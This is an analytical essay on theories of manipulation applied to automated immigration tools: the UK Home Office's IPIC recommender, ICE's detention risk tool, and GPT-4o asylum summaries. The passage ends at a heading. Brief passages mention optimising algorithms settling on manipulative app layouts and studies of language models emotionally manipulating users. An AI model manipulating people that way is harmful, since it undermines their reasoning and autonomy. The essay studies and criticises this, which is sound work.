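Klenk's own definition concerns only the person doing the influencing, who acts manipulatively if two things are true:

- They aim to get someone to do, think or feel something by a particular method.
- They disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Manipulators may know of excellent reasons for what they want someone to do and not care whether their method reveals them. Klenk's example is parents who want what is good for a small child but use whatever works. He counts this as manipulation, though he suspects it is often permissible. Automatic enrolment in a pension could count too. Employees may have good reasons to save, but an employer who chose the default only because it works did not care whether it showed them those reasons.

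Klenk suggests a test for app designers, using push notifications from the meditation app Headspace. Would the designers have chosen the notifications even if they gave users no reason to meditate? If so, perhaps because notifications bring people back to the app, they are manipulative. (Klenk's text gives the answers the wrong way round here, but his definition makes clear which he means.)

Klenk's account works well for software that nobody designed in detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an algorithm that tries out different layouts and notifications and keeps whichever ones increase purchases or time spent in an app. It might settle on a layout that people would call manipulative if a designer had chosen it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum require someone to intend the influence to be hidden, and here there may be nobody who did. On Klenk's account, the influence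 would be manipulative if the company did not care how the algorithm got its results.

In 2021 Klenk also suspected that machines might be unable to influence people in any other way, since most of them could not understand causes, let alone reasons. Language models now explain both, so this suspicion is outdated. His concern still applies to a system trained only to increase sales, because the training rewards any message that sells, including one that gives buyers no reason to buy.

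The main weakness of the definition is its breadth. Klenk accepts that a great many ordinary sales are manipulative under it, and says this is not a problem because "manipulative" need not be a criticism. But people who complain of manipulation are making an accusation. An auditor who found a casework system manipulative in Klenk's sense would still have to show that something was wrong with it.

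In other cases Klenk's definition is narrower than the hidden-influence account. The friends who posted articles about calories were not careless if they chose articles that would give the man real reasons to stay sober, and chose them for that reason, but the friends who paraded the martinis presumably were careless. The two accounts therefore classify both martini stories in opposite ways.

Klenk's definition also leaves open what it is to be manipulated. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, he proposes that manipulated behaviour is behaviour explained by an injustice, so technology could manipulate people without having intentions. Whether a company acted manipulatively would then be a separate question from whether its users were manipulated.

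### Whether manipulation always reduces autonomy

Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, criticise a different part of the account, the claim that manipulation undermines autonomy. They read Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum as making a conceptual claim, one that needs no research to confirm, like the claim that bachelors are unmarried. Klenk and Hancock think the link between manipulation and loss of autonomy is more like the link between bottles and plastic. Many bottles are plastic, but we have to investigate to find out whether a given bottle is, and the same goes for whether manipulation undermines autonomy.

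Klenk and Hancock imagine an app called Breakthrough, which helps its users escape social expectations and decide for themselves how to live. It reminds them of their goals and encourages them to reconsider their motives. Cordula, an avid user, stops seeing several old friends because the friendships now seem merely conventional, and starts training for a triathlon. She responds well to reasons and endorses her new life on reflection, so she meets two standard philosophical tests of autonomy. Klenk and Hancock still feel that the app has too much power over her, and they conclude that she is both autonomous and manipulated.

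The example isn't very effective against Susser and colleagues. Cordula knows what the app is for and uses it for that purpose, so nothing in the story suggests that the app's influence is hidden. Only someone who already accepts that manipulation can be open has reason to think the app manipulates her.

The second martini story would have been a better example for Klenk and Hancock. The man can explain that he stayed sober because alcohol is fattening and he worries about his weight. His explanation is true, and he might stand by it even after learning what his friends had done. By Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's own standard, he seems to have lost very little autonomy.

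In the Georgetown paper, Susser and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in holding that people are only ever part authors of their lives, and they accept that manipulators rarely take over a decision completely. One could therefore reply that hidden influence always reduces someone's control over a particular decision while leaving them autonomous in general. The man could not take into account a campaign he didn't know about, even though he endorses the decision it led him to.

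This reply preserves the conceptual link but makes it less useful. If the loss can be tiny, showing that a practice is manipulative does not show that it seriously threatens autonomy. That requires measuring how much control people lose, so Klenk and Hancock are right to ask for evidence. But they suggest studying the experiences that lead people to feel their autonomy is compromised, and people cannot feel an influence they never notice. Researchers would learn more by revealing the influence afterwards and asking people whether they still stood by their decisions.

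Some philosophers doubt the link between manipulation and loss of autonomy for other reasons. Sarah Buss argues that manipulators usually rely on their targets to make a choice, so they do not take the choice away. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Noggle answers that people with false beliefs can still choose but are less able to achieve what they want. He also describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into sticking to her decision may protect her autonomy overall, even if the manipulation reduces it for an evening.

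### Hiddenness in the work of 2025 and 2026

In recent work, philosophers have mostly stopped treating hiddenness as necessary for manipulation. In *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, De Marco and Davies announced a debate between Noggle and Shlomo Cohen, who also published a book on manipulation in 2025. The journal planned their exchange for September 2026 and commentaries by four other philosophers for March 2027.

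Cohen thinks that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation. According to the encyclopedia entry, he holds that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it resembles operating a person like a machine. Signs of this include lacking transparency, exploiting psychological vulnerabilities and departing from what people would expect in the situation. The last is close to what Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum mean by defeating reliable assumptions. Cohen therefore keeps much of their account but gives up its sharp boundary. He also counts a lot of harmless tact as manipulation and denies that manipulation is typically bad.

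Massimo Renzo (2025) holds that manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons. They get a person to do something that person has no good reason to do, or to do the right thing for the wrong reason. His view would cover an investor who buys a good fund only because a commission put it at the top of the list. Like Noggle's view, Renzo's treats the effect on the target's reasoning as essential and concealment as one way of producing that effect.

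AI researchers have been similarly flexible. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of how language models change people's beliefs, uses hiddenness, exploitation of vulnerabilities and targeting to identify emotional manipulation, but does not require all three. It also attributes to Noggle the view that manipulation is covert influence, although his encyclopedia entry argues against that definition. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as "often" covert. Checklists like these are convenient for labelling conversations, but they don't settle whether a conversation with only some of the listed features is manipulative.

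### One prompt, three versions

Suppose an immigration officer decides to grant an application that the software suggested refusing. A box appears with a message that four in five colleagues accept such suggestions, and the officer must confirm the override or cancel it. The agency has told all its staff that it added the box to reduce overrides and clear a backlog. The officer knows this and still believes the applicant qualifies, but refuses the application to avoid standing out.

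In another version, the agency conceals its aim and labels the box "Quality check". Officers assume that something in the file triggered it, but the box appears after every override.

In a last version, the box shows a genuine document from the file that supports refusal, and appears only if there is one. The agency has deliberately excluded documents that support a grant, but lets officers believe that the software picks out whatever matters most. The officer gives the displayed document too much weight and refuses.

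| Definition | Openly explained box | False quality check | One-sided document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | Not manipulation, because the officer knows the purpose | Manipulation, because the label hides the purpose | Manipulation, because the officer cannot easily see the selection |
| Noggle (Mistake Account) | Manipulation, because the officer acts from weakness of will | Manipulation, because the officer forms a false belief about the file | Manipulation, because the officer's attention is lopsided |
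| Klenk | Manipulation, because the agency cares only about reducing overrides | Manipulation, for the same reason | Not manipulation, because the agency chose a method that reveals reasons for refusal |

Klenk's verdict on the one-sided document is hard to accept. His definition concerns only whether a method reveals reasons for doing what the influencer wants, not whether it reveals reasons against it. The agency can therefore meet his standard by showing officers only the evidence that favours what it wants, provided that it takes care to show them that evidence.

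Noggle's verdict on the openly explained box depends on the officer's state of mind. An officer who calmly decided that fitting in mattered more than the applicant's claim would not be weak-willed, so the verdict might change, even though the applicant would be no better off. Barnhill's definition has a related problem, because it depends on whether the influence is likely to be against the target's own interests. A refusal that pleases the agency may serve the interests of the officer, who is the target, but harm the applicant.

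Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account explains why the false quality check and the one-sided document are wrong. In both, the agency exploits officers' trust in the screen. The account gives no reason to object to the openly explained box, but there the agency still presses an officer to set aside an honest judgment that the applicant was entitled to. That wrongs the applicant, however openly the agency does it.

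## The UK immigration tool whose advice is easier to accept than to reject

Immigration officers at the UK Home Office use a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends what to do next in a person's case. An officer can accept a recommendation without giving a reason, but has to give one to reject it. Privacy International, a London-based campaign group, calls this a "design nudge". On 18 August 2025 it complained about the tool to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

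Most of what outsiders know about IPIC comes from redacted training guides and an internal impact assessment, which the Home Office released after freedom of information requests. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025) describes these documents in detail.

### What the tool recommends

The Home Office uses IPIC for immigration enforcement, on people it may have the power to detain or remove. Officials write "business rules" that include or exclude people according to fixed conditions. The software applies these rules to the department's records and lists the matching cases in order of priority. It uses no machine learning. In a statement quoted in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office said that the tool saves staff from "searching for the next suitable action or record to consider".

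IPIC uses seventeen categories of personal data, including nationality, travel documents, criminal record, associations with other people, electronic monitoring data and markers for health problems or vulnerability.

There are guides for six areas of work:

- preparing people for removal from the UK
- handling failed applications to the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens stay after Brexit
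- moving people on immigration bail to digital reporting
- managing people who report regularly to the Home Office
- tracing people who have absconded
- passing people's details to other public bodies

The Home Office has redacted many of the recommendations. But it told inspectors that the rules for people who report include "detention on reporting", which means detaining them when they arrive. The data-sharing rules can lead to a bill from the National Health Service or an investigation into someone's benefits.

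The Home Office denies that officials use IPIC to decide on removal directions, bail or bail conditions. Privacy International accepts that this may be strictly true. For example, reporting is a bail condition, but digital reporting is only a way of carrying it out, so the tool can recommend digital reporting without recommending a bail condition.

### Accept, reject or hold

A manager sets up a working group for one kind of action and assigns officers to it. In some versions the manager can filter the cases by age or nationality, and the Home Office's equality assessment mentions using filters to find people for charter flights. In the removals version, a "get next" function sets the order in which officers see the cases.

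An officer who opens a case sees tabs for personal details, documents, reporting status, barriers to removal, harm, family status and vulnerability. The removals guide instructs officers to check the department's main casework databases before they decide. The guides for EU settlement cases and for people who report do not include this instruction at this stage.

An officer can accept the recommendation without giving a reason. To reject it, the officer must choose a reason from a drop-down menu and, in the removals version, update other databases so that IPIC does not recommend the person again. Officers must also give a reason, such as referral to a manager, to put a case on hold, and should do so only for a short time.

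The versions differ in other respects:

| Version | What a rejection requires | Hold available | Time to change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removals | A reason from a menu, with optional written detail | Yes | 5 days after accepting, 20 after rejecting |
| EU settlement | A reason from a menu or in an optional text box | Yes | Until the next weekly batch of cases |
| Digital reporting | A reason from a menu | Yes | 5 days after accepting, 20 after rejecting |
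| People who report | A reason | Yes | 5 days after accepting, 20 after rejecting |
| Absconders | A reason | Yes | 5 days after accepting, 20 after rejecting |
| Data sharing | A reason from a list, apparently with a written explanation if none fits | No | Unclear |

In the removals version, an officer who chooses "reason not listed" can leave the text box empty. Rejecting a case on that screen may therefore take only one more selection than accepting it, which is much less work than having to write an explanation.

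Accepting a recommendation may create more work overall than rejecting it. The Home Office told the ICO that accepting a recommendation does not carry it out, because staff must still enter the action in the main casework systems. In the digital reporting version, somebody has to set the person up to report digitally. But an officer deals with the menu straight away, while the later work may fall to a colleague.

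A rejection also leaves a reason on record that a manager can question. In the data-sharing guide, the Home Office asks managers to alert the team responsible for the rules if "too many cases have been rejected". Privacy International mentions no similar alert for acceptances. This difference may be justified, since a run of rejections could mean that a rule is faulty, but officers who know about the alert may feel safer accepting.

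### The complaint and the Home Office's position

Privacy International objects that officers must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and that they have less time to change an acceptance than a rejection. It argues that both rules discourage scrutiny, and that acceptances should receive more scrutiny because they are likely to harm the person concerned. It adds that pressure to clear a backlog gives officers a further incentive to approve whatever the tool recommends.

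The objection about time limits is the weaker of the two. A short deadline leaves less time to notice a mistaken acceptance, but an officer who knows about the deadline might take more care beforehand. The longer period after a rejection makes it easier to reopen a case for enforcement, but the Home Office may have chosen these periods just to act on accepted cases quickly.

The objection about reasons is stronger. The Home Office explains in the removals guide that reasons for rejection help it find problems in the rules or the data. This is sensible, because a rejection can reveal that a rule picked out the wrong person. But officers can also accept advice by mistake, and nobody learns about those mistakes from an officer who accepts without explanation.

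A Home Office evaluation found an "increased accepted rate" compared with earlier procedures. Privacy International treats this as a sign of rubber-stamping, but the rate would also rise if the tool selected more suitable cases. The evaluators also found that officers picked the "not listed" reason disproportionately often, perhaps because it was the quickest option or because the list was poor. *Bias in the Loop* found that reviewers made fewer corrections when correcting took more effort. Friction could plausibly affect officers using IPIC in the same way, but nobody has published a comparable test of the tool.

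The complaint also covers the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which the Home Office used in quarterly reviews of people wearing GPS ankle tags. It could recommend keeping the tag or switching to a handheld tracker, but not ending GPS tracking. Between 22 May and 14 August 2023, officials carried out 1,768 reviews. They kept 1,542 people on ankle tags, moved 210 to handheld trackers and ended monitoring for 16, or 0.9%. Nobody can say how much of this was due to the missing option without figures for similar reviews that didn't use the tool. But leaving out an option is a more serious design fault than asking for a reason, because an officer who wants to end monitoring has no standard form for doing so.

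The Home Office says it stopped using this tool in August 2023. Privacy International disputes this, citing a May 2024 letter that mentions a support tool. But the date of the review described in the letter is redacted, so the review could have taken place before August 2023.

In 2024, while resisting Privacy International's request for more information about IPIC, the Home Office told the ICO that the tool only makes recommendations, that a member of staff considers each one, and that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them. It also said that it encourages staff to reject any recommendation they consider inappropriate.

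The ICO accepted this account in a freedom of information case, so it did not examine whether officers' reviews were adequate under data protection law. It also accepted the Home Office's statement that IPIC involves no profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate people. According to Privacy International, the Home Office acknowledges in its impact assessment that IPIC does involve profiling.

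Privacy International wants the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing personal data through both tools, or at least to bring them into line with the law. As of May 2026, Privacy International's page on the case, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, listed no decision from the ICO. That is weak evidence about the likely outcome, since the ICO (2024) took about a year and a half to issue an enforcement notice after Privacy International raised concerns about GPS tagging in August 2022.

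### What is hidden, and from whom

Officers can see that IPIC requires a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one, and the removals guide explains why. They can reasonably assume that the Home Office wants information about faulty recommendations, and nothing disclosed so far suggests otherwise.

The extra work of rejecting the tool's advice may still exploit a weakness, since most people prefer to avoid extra work, especially when they have a backlog. But the Home Office does not appear to tailor it to individual officers. On Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account, the reason menu is therefore not manipulative, much as they declined to call Uber's visible pressure on drivers manipulative. Noggle and Klenk would also need evidence that somebody was trying to influence officers this way. The verdict would change if the Home Office had added the menu to raise the acceptance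 rate and falsely claimed it was for finding faults.

The recommendations themselves are harder to judge. The Home Office told the ICO that a business rule applies to "the widest possible pool of records", which managers can then narrow according to "operational demands or priorities". Somebody's case might therefore be near the top mainly because the Home Office is filling a charter flight to their country, though an officer could reasonably assume that the person's circumstances put it there.

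Officers working on that flight would presumably know this. An officer who did not know how broad the rules were might trust a recommendation too much. That could be a hidden influence if the Home Office deliberately withheld this information from officers. But the published guides do not show how much officers know, because the Home Office may let its staff see what it redacts for the public.

Privacy International reports that the Home Office's privacy notice does not mention IPIC and that migrants receive no explanation of how the tool uses their data. This secrecy may be unfair, but it doesn't usually manipulate them, because someone the tool recommends for detention has no decision to make.

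Voluntary departure could be an exception, because here the migrant does make a decision. The Home Office lists it among the actions that IPIC recommends, and some people who agree to leave can receive up to £3,000. If officials used IPIC's vulnerability markers to approach people when they were least able to refuse, and concealed why they had chosen that moment, the practice would have all three marks of manipulation. There is no evidence that they do this, but the possibility is a reason for the Home Office to disclose how it selects people for such offers.

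### The argument about gaming

The Home Office argues that migrants could use the rules to avoid enforcement, for example by making "spurious claims" so that the tool gives their cases a low priority. The ICO agreed that disclosing the redacted material would be likely to help people evade immigration controls, and that the public interest favoured withholding it.

Privacy International replied that people could not game a tool just by knowing what it recommends. They would also need to know how much weight each factor carries and be able to change those factors. The Home Office's argument is therefore stronger for information about things people can change, such as lodging a new claim to create a barrier to removal, than for information about fixed facts such as a date of birth or a past conviction. Publishing the exact test for barriers might well help people delay removal, but it is much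 harder to see how anyone could exploit a general statement confirming that IPIC exists and describing the kinds of action it recommends and the data it uses.

Telling someone that officers plan to detain them next Tuesday could defeat the plan, but Privacy International argues that telling them about the recommendation once they are in detention is unlikely to do the same harm. The Home Office can restrict people's data protection rights to protect immigration control, but it must justify this case by case and cannot exempt everyone it considers an illegal migrant.

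The risk of gaming also does not justify keeping the rules from officers. Officers cannot judge whether the tool made a mistake unless they know roughly why it selected a case.

### The person who bears the result

Susser and colleagues explain the harm of manipulation as a loss of autonomy for the person who decides. In IPIC, that person is the officer, who loses very little autonomy. Choosing a reason from a menu to reject the tool's advice takes a few seconds, and an officer who accepts the advice to avoid the trouble usually knows it. The migrant may lose their liberty, their benefits or their home in the UK.

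After an officer accepts an IPIC recommendation, other officials may have to authorise a detention or arrange a removal, and they can still stop it. A defender of IPIC could point to this check, but it works only if those officials look at the case afresh instead of assuming that the first officer did. The Home Office keeps recommendations for at least five years, and IPIC's search function shows whether officers accepted them. A later officer could easily treat an old acceptance as evidence, even if nobody gave a reason for it.

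As a further check in the data-sharing version, managers sample accepted and rejected cases. Inspectors reported in 2021 that staff also sampled 100 cases a month and checked matched cases by hand. Sampling can reveal a faulty rule, but it does little for a person whose case falls outside the sample.

An adequate objection to the extra effort IPIC requires to reject its advice has to begin with the officer's duty to the migrant to consider the case properly. That effort makes it slightly harder for the officer to act on a doubt that would protect the migrant. This objection applies even if the officer isn't deceived, so training officers to notice the nudge would not fully answer it.

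### The duty to make the decision

Immigration officials often have discretion, meaning that the law allows them to act but does not oblige them to. English public law already requires them to exercise that discretion themselves. They can follow a policy, but they may not "fetter their discretion" by applying it so rigidly that they ignore the individual case. They also may not let someone who lacks the legal power make the decision for them.

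Two older cases show how far an official may rely on someone else's view or on a fixed policy. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to extract minerals from farmland because the agriculture minister objected. The High Court quashed the refusal, since the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1971), the House of Lords allowed a department to have a firm policy on grants, as long as it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

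IPIC's business rules resemble such a policy, and officers may lawfully give them weight. But an officer who detained someone merely because IPIC recommended it would be leaving the decision to whoever wrote the rules. When deciding whether to detain someone, the officer must weigh how soon removal is likely, the risk to the public and the person's vulnerabilities. Privacy International found no guidance in the training materials on how to weigh such factors when reviewing a recommendation.

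The reason menu alone probably does not breach the duty, because officers remain free to reject the tool's advice. A court would want to know what they actually did. The question is also one for judges rather than the ICO, which enforces data protection law. To bring such a claim, a migrant would first have to find out that IPIC had played a part in the decision.

### Meaningful human involvement

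When Privacy International complained, Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, generally gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The rule still applied if a person merely signed off the decision. Under European guidance that Privacy International relies on, reviewers needed the authority to change the result and had to consider all the relevant data.

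The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. The Act does not otherwise say what makes involvement meaningful, but ministers can add detail through regulations.

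The new law is more permissive about when organisations can make significant decisions by automated means. They generally can if they inform people, let them make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits apply if a decision relies on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. These limits are relevant to IPIC because it processes health markers. Privacy International argues that neither tool would satisfy the new rules, because migrants receive too little information to challenge a decision.

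IPIC falls under these rules only if its recommendations count as significant decisions. The Home Office would say they only set priorities. Privacy International points to the *SCHUFA* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score could itself be an automated decision because banks almost always refused a loan if the score was poor. UK courts do not have to follow that ruling, but its reasoning would apply to IPIC if later officials nearly always acted on accepted recommendations.

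Whether officers are meaningfully involved also depends on how they review the cases. They could be, because they have the authority to reject a recommendation and can consult the underlying records. Officers' involvement looks less meaningful with the electronic monitoring tool. It calculated a "harm score" that helped set the minimum time a person had to wear an ankle tag, and Privacy International argues that officers had no authority to change that result.

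The Home Office could provide better evidence of whether officers adequately review IPIC's recommendations. Managers can already produce reports on activity in the tool for periods of up to six months. Acceptance rates alone would not be enough, because officers would also accept most recommendations from a good tool. The Home Office could have independent officers review a sample of accepted cases without seeing the recommendations. If they often disagreed with the original decisions, that would suggest the first reviews were inadequate.

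On the evidence so far, IPIC's reason menu does not manipulate officers. It is still wrong, because the Home Office asks officers to justify sparing someone from enforcement but not to justify pursuing them. Asking for a reason in both cases would be a modest improvement, though officers could pick one without reading the file.

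## The US detention tool that stopped recommending release

The Home Office made rejecting IPIC's advice slightly slower than accepting it. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and detains people for deportation, went further. Until June 2017, its Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) software advised officers to release some of the people they had arrested. ICE then removed that recommendation, although officers could still release people. Whether this manipulated the officers depends largely on whether they knew about the change.

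### How a score became a recommendation

ICE tested the RCA in Baltimore and Washington in 2012 and was using it nationwide by the end of January 2013. The tool was meant to reserve detention for people who might abscond or endanger the public. In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) describe its scoring rules, which they obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit against the government.

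An officer first records any special vulnerability, such as a serious illness or pregnancy. The software checks whether the law requires detention. It then scores the danger to the public, mostly from the person's criminal record, and the risk of flight, originally from interview answers about matters such as home and community ties. It converts each score into a low, medium or high rating, and the two ratings together determine the recommendation. At first there were four possibilities:

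- release
- detention with the option of release on bond, a sum of money that people lose if they fail to appear
- detention without bond
- "supervisor to determine", which leaves the decision to a supervisor

The officer must say whether they agree with the recommendation and give reasons if they do not. A supervisor then makes the final decision. As with IPIC, disagreeing takes more work than agreeing, and the recommendation determines whether the officer has to explain a detention or a release.

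Detained people can often ask an immigration judge to reconsider their detention, but they may wait weeks to be heard, and many have no lawyer to help them request a hearing.

### From four recommendations to two

ICE had changed the tool twice before 2017. Supervisors often rejected its advice to release people with minor criminal records, so in January 2014 ICE altered the scoring to bring the advice closer to their decisions. Two traffic offences in five years, for example, were now enough for a medium danger rating. Evans and Koulish found no sign that ICE had based the change on evidence of crimes committed by people it had released. In a memo to all field offices, ICE said it expected supervisors to override the tool less often. Because supervisors' past decisions had shaped the new advice, the override rate became a poorer measure of their independent judgment.

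In February 2015, ICE removed the bond recommendation. In the tool's first version, no combination of risk ratings led to detention without bond unless the law required it, and even someone with two high ratings could get a bond recommendation. After the change, five of the nine combinations led to detention without bond. ICE also replaced most of its measures of flight risk with tests based on the Obama administration's enforcement priorities, such as whether someone had entered the country after 1 January 2014.

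ICE removed the release recommendation from its risk assessment tool in June 2017, and Reuters reported the change in 2018. Techdirt's *ICE Rigged Its Vetting Tool* quotes a passage in which an ICE spokesman confirmed the removal and noted that staff could override the tool. ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* reports that the Department of Homeland Security, to which ICE belongs, said the change brought ICE into line with President Trump's executive order calling for an end to "catch and release".

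The tool could still leave the decision to a supervisor, although some critics concluded that it now recommended detention for everyone. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) reports that the tool left the decision to a supervisor two-thirds less often than before and recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

### Release rates before and after

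The most detailed public figures come from New York. David Hausman, then a doctoral student and formerly a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, analysed ICE's records on behalf of people suing the agency. *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020) covers 20,433 decisions by the New York field office between January 2013 and September 2019. Up to 5 June 2017, the office released 2,227 of 13,532 people (16%) and set bond for another 1,719 (13%). Of the 6,901 people it dealt with after that, it released 109 and set bond for 4.

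The software change cannot explain all of this. The office's detention rate had already risen from 60% in 2014 to 92% in 2015, the year ICE removed the bond recommendation. The number of cases halved that year, so the office may also have been arresting different kinds of people. Before June 2017 the tool recommended release in only 664 cases, so most of the 2,227 people ICE released had no release recommendation.

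The figures for people with low ratings for both danger and flight are more revealing:

| Year | Low-risk people | Tool recommended release | Tool left it to a supervisor | ICE released them or set bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 56 | 0 | 85 |
| 2014 | 331 | 234 | 1 | 215 |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 | 1 | 30 |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 0 | 47 |
| 2017 | 244 | 148 | 72 | 36 |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 144 | 5 |
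| 2019 (to September) | 70 | 0 | 62 | 3 |

All 148 release recommendations in 2017 came before the change in June. The New York office released or set bond for only 36 low-risk people in the whole year, so it must have detained at least 112 of the 148 without bond. Officials there were already rejecting most of the tool's advice to release people. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, a study of the same office, also blames officers for the blanket detention of low-risk people.

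In 2018 the tool left the decision on 144 low-risk people to a supervisor, and at least 139 of them stayed in detention without bond. Automation bias cannot explain these detentions, because the tool had not recommended them.

Hausman's 2025 article provides a better test of the software change, because he looks for a sudden jump in decisions at the date of the change, which separates its effect from slower trends. The share of people who were free to leave, either outright or on bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. Officers followed detention recommendations almost as often as before, although the tool now made many more of them. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who decided to release someone.

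Before the change, officers rejected well over half of the tool's release recommendations but almost none of its detention recommendations. Hausman suggests this may reflect officers' lack of independence, since they answer to supervisors in a way that judges do not. ICE also changed the flight-risk scores in June 2017, and Hausman could not separate the effect of the new scores from the effect of removing the release recommendation.

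### The New York lawsuit

In February 2020, the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) and The Bronx Defenders, a group of public defenders, sued ICE on behalf of people detained by its New York office. They argued that the office had an unannounced policy of detaining nearly everyone, although the law required it to consider each person individually.

ICE denied having such a policy and did not argue that one would be lawful. Its lawyers argued that the tool was only advisory, since a supervisor "makes the final discretionary determination". They also objected that the plaintiffs could not produce a letter or memo setting out the policy.

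In *Velesaca v. Decker*, Hellerstein (2020) found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that the policy existed. The judge held that they did not need a written policy, because ICE's own data strongly showed that the office had put the policy into effect. ICE pointed out that most of the people it arrested had criminal convictions or pending charges, but it did not claim that this proportion had changed markedly in 2017. Hellerstein ordered the office not to apply stricter release practices than it had used before 6 June 2017.

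The two sides settled in March 2022. According to Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022), ICE agreed to train officers, record the reasons for its initial decisions on a worksheet and send the plaintiffs' lawyers quarterly reports. These terms went further than asking officers for reasons only when they disagree with the software.

The settlement made little difference. Newsday reports that between the settlement and February 2025 the office released 0.8% of people and set bond for 0.4%. In 2025 Hellerstein ruled that ICE was breaching the settlement. The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* says that ICE must agree on a compliance plan, and that each day of non-compliance adds a day to the monitoring period. This outcome is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix IPIC by requiring reasons for acceptances as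 well as rejections.

The case was still open in July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. It is unclear whether ICE still uses the RCA for release decisions in 2026 or ever restored the release recommendation. The court's orders concern how New York officials make decisions, so ICE could comply without changing the software.

### What officers knew

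The best evidence that officers knew of the changes to the tool is the plaintiffs' court brief, which states that ICE announced them in an email to its field offices on 6 June 2017 (NYCLU, 2020). Officers could also have learned of the president's order from the news, and of the missing recommendation from the Reuters report a year later.

None of this shows what individual officers knew. The email may not have reached everyone who used the tool, and some recipients may not have read it. Users also may not have noticed the change on their own. In 2016 the tool made fewer than two release recommendations a week for low-risk people at the New York office, so an officer there could easily have gone weeks without seeing one. Officers hired after the change had no experience of the earlier version to compare it with.

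Official statements could be misleading too. According to one quoted in Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*, the tool could still make recommendations about bond after the change. But the tool had not recommended bond in New York since 13 February 2015.

Officers' behaviour does not settle the question either, because an officer would accept a detention recommendation whether they trusted the tool or treated the recommendation as an order. Supervisors were more willing to overrule releases, which suggests that at least some of them knew what ICE's leaders wanted, but this is little evidence of what the officers below them knew.

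An officer who had read the email would know that a recommendation to detain partly reflected a decision by ICE's leaders. The officer might feel unable to resist the pressure but would know where it came from. For this officer, the recommendation was close to an open instruction, which is not manipulation on Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account.

Until 5 June 2017, the tool recommended release for people who scored low enough. An officer who had not heard about the change could reasonably assume that it still did. After the change, nearly everyone got a recommendation to detain, so the recommendation was much weaker evidence about the person, but its wording did not show this. The tool still gave some people low risk ratings, which might have made an attentive officer suspicious.

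Removing the release recommendation also exploited a weakness, since officers seldom questioned advice to detain. But ICE did not tailor the change to particular officers, and the email is evidence that ICE did not intend to hide it from them. If some officers never found out, ICE may just have been careless. Klenk would be more willing to call this manipulation, because the official explanation for the change cited an executive order and offered no evidence that the people affected were dangerous or likely to abscond.

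Evans and Koulish also write about manipulation, but they mean that ICE manipulated the tool. An agency can rig its software without deceiving the staff who use it. On the available evidence, ICE probably did not deceive its officers, though testimony that managers had kept the change from them would alter that conclusion.

ICE's conduct was wrong for another reason. If it had openly ordered officers to detain nearly everyone, lawyers could have challenged the order at once. ICE acknowledged that such a policy would conflict with immigration law, at least without formal rule-making. Changing the software allowed it to pursue much the same result while telling a court that officials still considered each person individually. Evans and Koulish report that ICE did not show the tool's results to migrants, their lawyers or the immigration judges who reviewed detention, so even if every officer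 had read the email, the people in detention would not have known that the tool could no longer recommend their release.

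## AI summaries in UK asylum decisions

One of the Home Office's two asylum tools summarises the claimant's interview, and the other summarises conditions in the country the claimant left. Neither recommends a decision, unlike ICE's software, which recommended whether to detain someone. An officer decides whether the claimant gets protection, but a summary can still affect that decision through what it leaves out or puts first, even if nobody meant it to.

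### What goes in and what the officer sees

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool (ACS) turns the transcript of an asylum interview, which can run to 50 pages or more, into a short document. The pilot version's summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the technology simple.

The Asylum Policy Search tool (APS) works like a chatbot. An officer types a question, and the software finds and summarises relevant passages from the Home Office's country policy notes and its answers to earlier requests for country information. APS gives references, and the Home Office expects officers to open the full documents.

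The British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group reported in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) that both tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) points out that the Home Office has publicly mentioned only "a Large Language Model". All asylum officers had APS by July 2025, and ACS followed in April 2026.

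OpenAI told WIRED that it would retire GPT-4 in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). If that includes GPT-4o, the Home Office will need a new model, which may make different mistakes, so earlier test results will be a poor guide to its performance.

### The pilots

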